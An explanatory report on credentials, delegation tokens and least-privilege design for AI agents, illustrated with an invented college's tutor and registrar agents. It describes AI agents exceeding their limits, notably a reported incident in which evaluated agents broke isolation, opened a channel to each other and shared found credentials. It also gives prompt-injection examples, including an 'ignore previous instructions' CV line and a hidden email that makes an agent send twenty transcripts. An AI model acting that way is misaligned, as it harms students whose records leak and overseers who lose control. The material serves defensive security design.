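# Identity credentials and least-privilege permissions for AI agents in institutions

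## Agents, credentials and least privilege explained

Institutions use credentials and permissions to control who may do what in their computer systems. A credential is the data that a person or program presents to prove its identity or authority, such as a password or a digital key. A permission determines what the holder may read or change. Colleges have long relied on both, mostly for people and for software that does one fixed job. AI agents now work in the same systems but do not fit well into either category.

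An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read or change something in another system, for example, to search a mailbox or edit a grade. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop in which a user states a task in ordinary language and a model calls one tool after another to complete it.

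Larkfield College, an invented institution, uses two agents. The tutor answers students' questions in one course, Chemistry 110. To do this, it reads course materials and the asking student's own work in the learning management system (LMS), the software that runs courses. The registrar's agent handles transcript requests and enrolment changes. It reads a shared mailbox, looks students up in the student information system (SIS), which holds the official records, and sends out transcripts. If the agents go wrong, the tutor may show one student another's marks, and the registrar's agent may send an academic record to a stranger.

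### One question to the tutor, step by step

Ruth, a student in Chemistry 110, signs in to the LMS with her password and a code from her phone. She opens the tutor and asks why she lost marks on the titration lab.

The program that hosts the tutor combines her question with the tutor's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the language model as text. The model cannot open the LMS itself. It can only produce text, so it produces a request in a fixed format to call the tool that fetches a submission, specifying the course, the assignment and Ruth's student number.

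The request goes to an enforcement point, software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. The enforcement point identifies Ruth as the requester from her sign-in and checks that the tool is on the tutor's list and that the student number is hers. If so, the host program attaches an access token and passes the call to the LMS. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that specifies what its holder may do at a given service.

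The LMS then runs its own checks. To establish identity, it confirms that the token is genuine, has not expired and belongs to the tutor. It also reads the token's scopes, the named permissions written into it, to see whether they cover submissions in Chemistry 110. If every check passes, it returns Ruth's lab report with her instructor's comments. The host adds these to the model's input, and the model either makes another call, perhaps for the marking guide, or writes its answer. The LMS runs the same checks on every further call.

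No step in this sequence relies on the model to decide what it may see. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that "the model proposes", and other software has to establish who is asking, decide, enforce the decision and record it. A line in the tutor's instructions that forbids it to show one student another's work is useful, but it is not an enforcement point, because a model usually but not always follows such instructions.

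Both checks are needed because each has access to different information. Surapani and colleagues compare six places where an enforcement point can sit, from a guard beside the model to the service that holds the records. They find that software near the model has the most information about the task but is easier to bypass, while software near the records is harder to bypass but often receives only the identity attached to the credential. At Larkfield, the tutor's token covers every submission in the course. If the model had filled in a classmate's number, the LMS on its own would have returned the classmate's report, and only the check that had information about Ruth could have refused the request.

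### Identification, authentication, authorization, delegation

People often run these terms together, and a rule that confuses them will leave a gap.

Identification is the claim to a name. The tutor's call arrives at the LMS under the label "chem110-tutor", but the label alone doesn't prove that the tutor sent it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication in its glossary as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. The LMS authenticates the tutor when it confirms that the college's own sign-on service issued the token to the tutor.

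Authorization determines what an authenticated party may do. For example, if the registrar's agent requests a change to a chemistry grade in the LMS, the LMS authenticates the agent but rejects the request because nobody has given the agent authority over grades.

Delegation means that a principal lets an agent act for it, and the record names both. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose identity a system recognises when deciding on access; Saltzer and Schroeder call it "the unit of accountability". When a clerk named Tom Birch tells the registrar's agent to send Ruth's transcript to a graduate school, the SIS log should show that the agent sent it for Birch. If the agent used Birch's own login, which is called impersonation, the log would show only Birch, and an investigator could not tell his actions from the agent's. Many institutions already have a similar problem. Surapani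 and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

### Least privilege

The standard rule for how much the tutor's token should allow comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote half a century ago that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. If the tutor cannot write grades, for example, anyone investigating a wrong grade can rule it out.

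Their opening example comes from an airline. A human reservation agent is allowed to book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent is also allowed to print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Both employees use the same data but can access it in different forms. The tutor needs the same kind of restriction. It can fetch the work of the student who is asking, but it has no tool that lists the class.

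Two of their other principles make least privilege workable. The first is to deny access by default and permit only what the rules list. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the college forgets to list something the tutor may do, the tutor fails at a legitimate task and someone complains. If the college instead listed what the tutor may not do, an omission would leave the tutor with access it should lack, and in normal use no one would notice. The second principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, so Ruth's second tool call is checked as carefully as her first.

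Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves careful review but may still be acceptable. Later writers also limit how long a right should last. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, hold that any extra right a program needs for one action should end with that action.

### The confused deputy

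A program can have exactly the authority its job requires and still use it on behalf of the wrong person. Hardy illustrated this in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and Tymshare gave it permission to write in SYSX so that it could store them in a file there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging text overwrote the billing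 records.

Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and could not find one. The part that wrote the output was correct at first, and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would have helped little, since SYSX held other sensitive files and some people had legitimate reasons to send output to that directory. The compiler "serves two masters", in Hardy's phrase. It had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

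Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, and soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file cannot pass a capability for it, so the trick fails even if nobody foresaw it.

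The registrar's agent is in much the same position as that compiler. It has authority over every student's record, but it takes requests from students who are each entitled only to their own. If the SIS checks only the agent's token, a student who writes in with a classmate's student number will get that classmate's transcript.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a document, message or web page that gets an agent to follow someone else's instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score applicants' CVs, and one applicant hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

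Prompt injection can work because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved document reach the language model as a single sequence, from which it predicts what comes next. A similar-looking database flaw, SQL injection, lets an attacker type commands into a form field. Engineers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data apart, so the database engine cannot run data as commands. A language model has no such partition. David C thinks it may never get one, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

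Suppose that a transcript request reaches Larkfield's shared mailbox with a hidden paragraph, in white type on a white background, that says to send the records of twenty named students to the same address. The model treats the paragraph as part of its task and calls the transcript tool twenty times. Because the SIS authenticates the agent and the agent's scope covers sending transcripts, every check passes and the twenty records leave the college. Surapani and colleagues describe the same kind of attack on an agent that reads invoices. They note that, unlike in the case of Hardy's compiler, the hostile request arrives inside content that the agent was supposed to read, and a probabilistic model acts on it rather than fixed code. They also argue that the harm depends on the authority the agent holds at that moment, not on how clever the text is.

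The registrar's agent has private data, reads mail from anybody, and can send messages out, a risky combination that the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent any two of these properties without human approval but requires approval for all three, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The rule is a useful rough guide, but it misses some attacks. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher whose conference talk is the subject of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, said that researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

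Models have become much harder to fool. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, and 16.5% of the time against the most resistant model from any other company. That is real protection for a tutor that might otherwise give a silly answer, but weaker protection for transcripts, because an attacker can keep trying and the college cannot recall a record it has sent.

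To limit what a fooled model can do, David C therefore recommends that its privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. He credits this rule to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a stranger can email the registrar to ask for a transcript but cannot issue one, so an agent reading that email should be able to do no more than log the request.

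### Why least privilege is harder for an agent

Following that rule requires permissions that change while the program runs, which most software doesn't need. A phone app does a fixed set of things. Its developer picks the permissions it needs from a list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to judge whether the app needs each one. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that none of this is true of an agent. No developer wrote a policy for Ruth's question, because no one knew she would ask it. An analyst can't study the program in advance either, because the model works out the steps as it goes.

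Their example is an agent in a web browser that is asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, that the work is done. Least privilege here means access only to that issue and its comment box, and to nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything, so its permissions should shrink. The college, or whoever runs the agent, could clear the model's working text and derive a new policy, which is secure but discards useful context. Otherwise it has to derive the new policy while the working text still includes text written by strangers, which may influence the result.

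Zhang and colleagues also point out that an agent's plan shifts with each new fact or clarification, so access rules written by hand soon stop fitting. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized the general difficulty in 1975, writing that fixed permissions are fairly easy to design but permissions that running programs can change are not. To learn whether a user named O'Hara can reach a file, one must check whether O'Hara is on its access list, then whether O'Hara can alter the list, then whether O'Hara can alter the rule on who alters the list. An agent that can request more access for itself raises the same series of questions.

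Surapani and colleagues would want to restrict more than which tools the tutor sees. They would also want to limit it to tools the current step needs, and to restrict whose work it can request, how much of the record it gets back, and what it may pass on to any helper agent. A scope called "read submissions" covers little of that. Even with all these limits, an agent can infer sensitive information by combining what it reads. Late work, absences and a few messages to the instructor may each be harmless to read, but together reveal that a student is ill.

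How much this matters depends on the agent. The case against fixed permissions is very strong for the browser agent, which can reach whatever its user can reach. The tutor has only a handful of tools in a single course, and a careful person could list in an afternoon nearly everything it will legitimately need, so it is closer to the phone app. The registrar's agent is harder to place because its tasks are routine but its instructions arrive in mail that anyone can send.

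Proposals for dealing with this take four approaches. The first is to give each agent its own account under the identity standards that institutions already use. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to demonstrate how such standards apply to agents. The second is to give agents verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that a third party can check against the issuer's public key, so that another college can tell whose agent has contacted it. The third is to give an agent permissions one task at a time and remove them when the task ends. The fourth is to have software strip each record down to what the task requires before the agent receives it.

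## The case for giving each agent its own account

Colleges have given accounts to people and programs for decades, and the simplest proposal is to do the same for agents. Each agent would have its own account in the sign-on service that already handles staff, so that its permissions and log entries are tied to the agent rather than to whoever started it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the large companies that sell identity software take this view.

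Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026), an article about research by the identity company Okta, gives the commercial version of the argument. An agent needs shipping information to check on a delivery, and a further permission to change the address. A shop can enforce that difference more easily if the agent has its own identity. If an order goes wrong, the shop also has to find out which agent acted and what it had permission to do, which is harder with shared accounts.

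Few organisations seem to work this way yet. SailPoint, another identity company, found that 79% of enterprises had agents in production but only 2% had identity controls designed for them, according to Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026). SailPoint sells such controls. The same research found that 24% of enterprises govern agent security, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on what one counts. Even on the higher figure, most enterprises that run agents would lack that governance.

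### NIST's project

NIST's February 2026 concept paper consisted largely of questions. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. They also asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment, and how to tell whether a user who is allowed to see several pieces of data separately is also allowed to see what an agent makes by combining them. They limited the project to agents inside an enterprise and put off agents from untrusted outside sources.

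NIST received about 650 responses to its identity consultation by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt the existing standards or replace them, and that more wanted to adapt them. That majority is weak evidence for adapting them, since many respondents presumably build or sell products that use those standards. Galluzzo also admitted that NIST had started early: "Normally, standards are in a much more mature place" when it begins this kind of work.

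NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) describes current practice and is as critical of static API keys as it is of people who hand their own logins to agents. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. It does not prove who is sending it, it usually opens the whole of a service, and people leave it in configuration files and logs. A key can work for years, even if the agent using it exists for only a few minutes. Modern tokens do not automatically fix this, because an organisation can still give them far too broad a scope. An agent with broad access may then reach its goal by a route nobody expected, and even a tightly limited one may find and use a forgotten credential.

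Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an incident during cybersecurity evaluations of OpenAI's agents. The evaluators intended about 1,200 agents to operate in isolation, but the agents set up a channel between themselves. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared the access information with one another.

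NIST's ten design tenets followed on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes them, the tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system should separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log it cannot alter. No single tenet is enough to stop a confused deputy attack, so NIST combines delegation, least privilege, separation of policy, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

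NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for sign-in systems, similarly says that people expect fine-grained control from an identity layer that is still maturing. NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets in its laboratories and then publish a practice guide with build details. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that the demonstration outlined in September concerns software development, which differs from the work of a registrar's office. For now, the case for separate agent accounts rests mostly on how well the same methods have worked for people and ordinary software.

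A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. The project page of the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, is therefore now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI agent" on that page means the same as "AI agent" in the February paper.

### One transcript, from registration to revocation

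Before the registrar's agent runs, Larkfield creates an entry for it in the college directory. The entry gives the agent a unique name, describes its job, lists the systems it may reach and names Margaret Doyle, the registrar, as its owner of record, the person who answers for it. A standard called SCIM lets the college copy the account to the LMS and the SIS automatically, and later remove it from both. Only the IT office can edit the entry. SailPoint expects enterprises to adopt the same separation, so that no agent can change its own permissions or switch off the monitoring.

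The running program then has to prove that it is the registrar's agent. If it used a password stored in a configuration file, anyone who read the file could impersonate the agent. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, avoids the stored password by giving an identity to a workload, which is a program running on a particular machine. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, checks the program from outside, looking at details such as which machine it is on and which system account started it. If these details match what the college registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate in the name spiffe://larkfield/registrar-agent and renews it before it expires.

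The certificate proves that the right program is running in the right place, but it doesn't show whether hidden text in an email has manipulated the model.

At 10:00 Tom Birch, the clerk, signs in to the agent's web page with his password and a code from his phone. He asks the agent to send Ruth's transcript to Hadley Graduate School and confirms the details on a form. The agent's program now has a token from Birch's session and its own SPIFFE credential. It sends both to the college's sign-on service and requests a new token for the student information system (SIS).

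This request follows OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application limited access to another without handing over a password. The particular procedure is token exchange, which became a standard in 2020 as RFC 8693. The sign-on service checks both credentials, applies the college's policy and issues a token that lasts five minutes. Birch's password never reaches the agent. The contents of the token might look like this:

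```
{
  "iss": "larkfield-signon",
  "sub": "tom.birch",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://larkfield/registrar-agent" },
  "aud": "larkfield-sis",
  "client_id": "registrar-agent",
  "scope": "transcript.send",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "transcript_release",
      "student": "20418",
      "recipient": "Hadley Graduate School"
    }
  ],
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "jti": "7f3c-91ab",
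  "cnf": { "jkt": "Qm3v...x9A" }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The issuer, Larkfield's sign-on service. The SIS checks the token's signature against this service's public key. |
| sub | The subject, the person whose authority the agent is using. |
| act | The actor, the agent that is making the call. |
| aud | The audience, the one service that should accept the token. The LMS would reject it. |
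| client_id | The agent's name in the sign-on service's list of applications. |
| scope | The general permission, here to send transcripts. |
| authorization_details | The particular student and recipient that the permission covers. |
| iat, exp | The times of issue and expiry, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. These are 10:00 and 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. |
| jti | A serial number, which lets an investigator match a log entry to this token. |
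| cnf | A fingerprint of the agent's public key, shortened here. |

The act field makes this delegation by identifying the agent as the party acting for Birch. Without it, the agent's name would appear only in client_id, as the application that requested the token. Doyle, the owner of record, does not appear in the token because she answers for the agent in general and did not ask for this transcript. An investigator who needs her name can find it in the directory entry.

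The cnf field helps prevent the use of stolen tokens. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. NIST suggests Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth that ties the token to a key. The agent's program holds a private key that it never sends anywhere. It uses this key to sign a short proof for each call, which includes the time, the address of the request and a fingerprint of the token. The SIS checks that the key behind the signature matches the key fingerprint in cnf. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot use it, because they cannot sign the proof without the private key.

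An intruder who controls the agent's own server can still use the key. DPoP also doesn't protect against theft of the issuer's signing key. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*, a report on federal guidance from September 2026, mentions foreign attackers who forged tokens after the theft of a commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. A forger with the issuer's signing key can write a fingerprint of his own key into cnf. Larkfield should therefore guard the sign-on service's signing key more closely than any agent's key.

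When the call arrives, the SIS repeats the checks the LMS made on the tutor's token, and also checks the audience, proof and authorization details. If everything matches, it sends the transcript and records the token's serial number and that registrar-agent requested the transcript on behalf of tom.birch.

Suppose Doyle learns at 10:02 that the agent is sending transcripts to the wrong schools. The IT office disables the agent's account, and the sign-on service stops issuing it tokens. But the token from 10:00 works until 10:05, because the SIS verifies the signature without checking with the sign-on service. A college that finds five minutes too long can have the SIS check with the service on every call, but then each call takes longer, and every call fails when the service is down. If instead Birch leaves the college, IT disables his account. The agent can then no longer get tokens in his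 name, but it can keep working for the other clerks.

### Only what both parties may do

When a token names both an agent and the person it acts for, the usual rule is that the agent may perform only the operations that both accounts allow. This set is A ∩ P, where A is the set of operations the agent's account allows and P is the set the person's account allows.

The agent's account might cover looking up students, sending transcripts and changing enrolments, while Birch's covers looking up students, sending transcripts and correcting home addresses. When acting for Birch, the agent could only look up students and send transcripts. It could not change an enrolment, because Birch has no authority to do so. It also could not correct an address, because its own account does not cover that, although Birch could do it himself in the SIS.

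*Agent identity and permission management*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, requires that an agent working on behalf of a user stay within that user's permissions. The agent also should not inherit everything the user can do. FedScoop gives the example of an acquisition specialist who can reach several document repositories. An agent that summarises documents in one of them may need to read a particular dataset there, but it does not need to modify records or query the other repositories.

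This prevents Hardy's confused deputy problem when the person asking has signed in. If a student signs in and gives a classmate's number, the request fails because P contains only that student's own record, even though the agent's account has access to every record in the SIS.

The shared mailbox is different because an email doesn't authenticate anybody, so there is no P to apply. AWS treats work like this, started by a schedule or an event rather than a user, as a separate pattern. Doyle owns the agent, but her name shouldn't go in the sub field, because her permissions cover nearly everything and the rule would then restrict nothing. Larkfield does better to follow the rule David C recommends and let the agent act under its own name, with a very small A that only lets it read the email and add a request to a queue. When Birch opens and confirms the request, the agent gets a token that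 names him.

The token exchange standard provides fields for both names but leaves the policy to whoever runs the sign-on service. A token can carry both names and still allow everything in A if nobody has configured the service to enforce the overlap. A reviewer at Larkfield could test this in a few minutes by having Birch ask the agent for an enrolment change and then an address correction, both of which the system should refuse.

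### Narrower tokens and newer specifications

Birch and the agent may both send any student's transcript, so the overlap rule would not stop the twenty transcripts in the hidden-paragraph attack if the agent were acting for him at the time. The authorization_details field would limit Birch's token to one student and one recipient, so the SIS would refuse the other nineteen. The field comes from Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), a 2023 extension to OAuth that, as NIST explains, arose from concern about coarse, fixed scopes. The college sets its scopes in advance, whereas a RAR entry is structured data for one occasion.

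It then matters who fills in the entry. If the model copies the student number and the recipient from an email, whoever wrote the email has chosen them. At Larkfield they come from the form that Birch confirms, which works as long as he keeps reading it even after dozens of requests in a day. The SIS also has to support the entry, and an older system may support only scopes.

A single request can pass through several programs inside the SIS, such as one that assembles the record, one that produces the document and one that sends it. If each program passes Birch's token along, more programs hold a credential that can be used to access the SIS from outside. If they drop it, the last program has no record of who asked for what. Transaction Tokens, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also publishes OAuth, would replace the outside token on entry with a short-lived internal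 one that carries the person, the program and the purpose of the request unchanged from step to step. NIST hopes this kind of token will also help narrow authority as one party delegates to another.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to other software. Booth and colleagues note that MCP mainly uses OAuth for authorization and follows the draft of version 2.1. The MCP specification of November 2025 requires the agent's program to name the tool server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens that name any other service and must not forward the token it received. Without the ban on forwarding, a tool server for the LMS could take a token from the registrar's agent and try it at the SIS.

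MCP makes authorization optional. A tool server that runs on the same machine as the agent takes its credentials from that machine's settings, which may well include a static key. A college therefore can't tell from a vendor's statement that a product "supports MCP" whether the product checks tokens. The protocol also had four dated versions between November 2024 and November 2025, so a contract that refers to it should give the version's date.

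NIST mentions two more specifications in progress at the IETF. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) extends workload identity to programs that work across several systems. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant would let a college's sign-on service vouch for a user to another application, so that the college, rather than each user, decides which applications an agent may connect to. A 2025 draft for agents would let an application name the agent when it asks a user for consent. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them. A college can reasonably require the published standards, which include token exchange, RAR and DPoP, and ask vendors how they plan to handle those still in draft.

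### When the identity is valid and the action is wrong

Several readers replied to NIST's August post that identifying agents and giving them access is the easier problem. One of them, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies, had written a paper, *Identity Is Not Authority*, on how a system can then establish an agent's authority for a specific consequential action. Another reader pointed out that an agent can switch tools or find a different path to its goal halfway through a task, so its work can drift from what the person asked for even when every identity is known and each authorization is valid. iProov, a company that sells identity checks, similarly worries about agents that present a valid passkey when nobody has verified what they intend to do.

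The objection is right about identity alone, but the proposal also limits permissions. Birch's token identifies the registrar's agent as the caller and limits the call to one transcript and one school for five minutes. If the agent strays from that task and requests another student's record, the request is denied.

The permission still allows other errors. Suppose Doyle, who may change enrolments, asks the agent to drop a student from one section of a chemistry course, and it drops the student from the other. If the token covers that student's enrolments, either change passes every check. Another of NIST's readers noted that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. An even narrower token could name the section, but at some point filling in the details takes as long as making the change by hand.

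SailPoint expects organisations to go further and verify an agent's business purpose before each call. That can work if the purpose comes from somewhere other than the model, such as an open request in the registrar's queue. If the agent supplies its own purpose, a model that has been fooled will produce a plausible one.

A discussion group at the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, set out to extend Kantara's framework for human identity risks to cover agents, but decided that agents needed a separate one. Anyone can create an agent without a standard process for issuing credentials, and can copy it freely. Kantara's list of risks includes identities that outlive their agents and dormant credentials that an attacker can use. Giving each account an owner of record and an expiry date addresses both risks fairly well, as it does for the accounts of departed staff.

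"Identity drift," Kantara's term for an agent's capabilities growing while its permissions stay the same, is a harder problem. If the vendor replaces the model behind the registrar's agent, the account and its owner don't change, but the agent may now be able to do things that nobody considered when they approved it. Larkfield would have to review the account whenever the agent gets a new model or tool. A smaller problem is that two copies of the agent under one name look identical in the log unless the college gives each running copy its own identifier.

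### Chains of agents

The discussion so far has assumed that one person delegates to one agent, but agents can also call other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation paper (South, Nagabhushanaradhya et al., 2025), treats this recursive delegation as a separate problem.

Token exchange can record a chain of agents. Each new agent exchanges the token it received for one that lists the current agent in the act field, with the earlier agents nested inside. But under RFC 8693, the earlier agents are informational only, and services must not consider them in access decisions.

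Larkfield has decided that the tutor should never handle financial information. Ruth asks the tutor why she can't register for next term, and it passes the question to the registrar's agent, which may look up holds on a student's account. The new token names Ruth as the subject and the registrar's agent as the actor. Both are entitled to see her holds, so the SIS returns a note about her unpaid fees, which appears in her conversation with the tutor. The overlap rule worked correctly for Ruth and the registrar's agent, but it didn't include the tutor's limits. To preserve those limits, the sign-on service would have to limit each new token to permissions that every agent in the chain has.

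Even that would not separate requests handled by the same agent. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several principals within a single task. If the registrar's agent handles ten students' requests in one session, it can use the correct token for each and still have all ten records in the text the model uses to write its next message.

WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, warns that anyone whose design depends on deep chains of agents should "expect to pioneer". A college has little reason to depend on such chains. Larkfield can forbid its agents to call one another and have the tutor send Ruth to the registrar's page, though she would need one more click.

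Larkfield has less choice about agents that belong to somebody else. If Hadley's admissions agent writes to ask for Ruth's transcript, Larkfield's sign-on service has no account for the agent, and nothing in the message proves that Hadley sent it.

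## The case for credentials that outsiders can verify

Larkfield could open an account for Hadley's agent. But its students apply to hundreds of schools, so it would soon have hundreds of outside accounts and no reliable way to learn that a school had retired an agent. Some writers would rather have each agent carry proof that a stranger can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general scheme for this.

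SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) urge NIST to test credentials that outsiders can verify. SpruceID builds such identity systems, so it has an interest in the outcome. It accepts OAuth and SPIFFE as a foundation, but argues that they do not fully cover permissions that travel between organisations, chains of delegation, or checks that work offline. NIST's project is unlikely to fill the gap soon, because it leaves outside agents for later. Booth and colleagues do not list verifiable credentials or decentralized identifiers, the two technologies that SpruceID would add, among their standards.

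### Authenticated delegation

South and colleagues want outsiders to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action it is attempting. In one of their examples, a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent. If neither can authenticate the other, an impostor could submit fraudulent claims, and the insurer might reject genuine ones because it can't tell the difference.

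The scheme puts the proof in three tokens. It uses OpenID Connect, which adds sign-in to OAuth, and relies on an OpenID provider to confirm who has signed in.

Suppose Paul Reyes, an admissions officer at Hadley, wants an agent to collect applicants' transcripts. He signs in through Hadley's provider, which issues an ID token that identifies him, as it does when he opens his email. He then registers the agent and gets an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can also describe its limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can't process video but logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as able to do whatever a doctor can, and the agent recommends a diagnosis without using a specialist's recorded assessment. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have prompted a person to watch the recording.

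Last, Reyes signs a delegation token. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission ends, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) of each of the other two tokens. Larkfield checks the provider's signature on the first two tokens and Reyes's signature on the third. It also confirms that the hashes match the first two tokens, which stops anyone from attaching Reyes's delegation to a different agent. If the permission is still in force, Larkfield checks whether it covers the request.

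Hadley would have some work to do first, since few admissions officers have a private key for signing documents. More importantly, Reyes has no right to Ruth's record and so cannot delegate one. Larkfield releases a transcript only with the student's consent, which has to come from Ruth.

### The transcript request, document by document

The holder of a verifiable credential keeps it and shows it to whoever needs to see it. South and colleagues treat such credentials as an alternative or addition to an OpenID provider's tokens. The OpenID provider takes part in every sign-in, so it can track which services an agent visits. The issuer of a verifiable credential signs it once and need not take part again. If the format supports it, the holder can also reveal only some of the credential's claims.

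To check a signature, Larkfield needs the signer's public key. It can find the key through a decentralized identifier (DID), a name that its owner creates without a central registry. The owner publishes a DID document listing the public keys, either on an ordinary web server or on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties copy and none can quietly alter. Hadley could use its own website.

Ruth's transcript would require four signed documents:

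| Document | Signed by | Held by | What it states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student credential | Larkfield | Ruth, on her phone | This key belongs to student 20418. |
| Agent credential | Hadley | Hadley's agent | This key belongs to an agent of Hadley's admissions office. |
| First grant | Ruth | Hadley, which copies it to its agent | Hadley may obtain Ruth's transcript and enrolment dates until 31 January. |
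| Second grant | Hadley | Hadley's agent | This agent may obtain Ruth's transcript until 15 December. |

Hadley's agent contacts Larkfield's transcript service, which replies with a random number that it uses only once. The agent combines the number with its documents, signs the package with its private key and sends it back. Larkfield looks up the agent's DID document, finds the public key and checks the signature. This shows that the sender holds the agent's private key, and the fresh number stops anyone from replaying an earlier package.

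Larkfield then confirms that Hadley signed the agent's credential, that Hadley is on its list of trusted issuers, and that the credential names this agent and has not expired. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) specifies much the same sequence. Hadley's agent should run the same checks on Larkfield, or a fraudster could pose as Larkfield and supply a false transcript.

The permissions are in separate documents because credentials and permissions do different jobs. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, proposes the delegation grant, which transfers a limited amount of authority from one party to another, whereas a credential only describes its holder. Each grant in a chain must allow no more than the one before it:

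scope(DGᵢ₊₁) ⊆ scope(DGᵢ)

Here DGᵢ is the i-th grant, and ⊆ means everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Ruth's grant covers {transcript, enrolment dates} and Hadley's covers {transcript}, so the chain is valid. If Hadley's agent gives the job to a helper, it can pass on the transcript but not the enrolment dates, because it never received authority over them. If Hadley had written "disciplinary file" into the second grant, Larkfield would reject the chain.

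Saavedra Martinez has the verifier make seven checks. Each grant must have the correct format and a valid signature, be within its dates, stay within the scope of the previous grant, and remain unrevoked. The agent must also hold the key that its grant names, and the chain of grants must lead back, without loops, to someone the verifier trusts. In this case that person is Ruth, whose key Larkfield certified. If the verifier can't complete a check, for example because a revocation server is down, it refuses the request.

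This would fix the problem with the tutor and the registrar's agent, where the overlap rule lost the tutor's limits. The tutor could pass on only the permissions it held, which did not cover financial information. By contrast, *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's token exchange does not itself compute narrower permissions at each step. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a rival design, acknowledges that delegation grants build the narrowing into the credential. Larkfield's software still has to compare the scopes, but the documents contain everything it needs.

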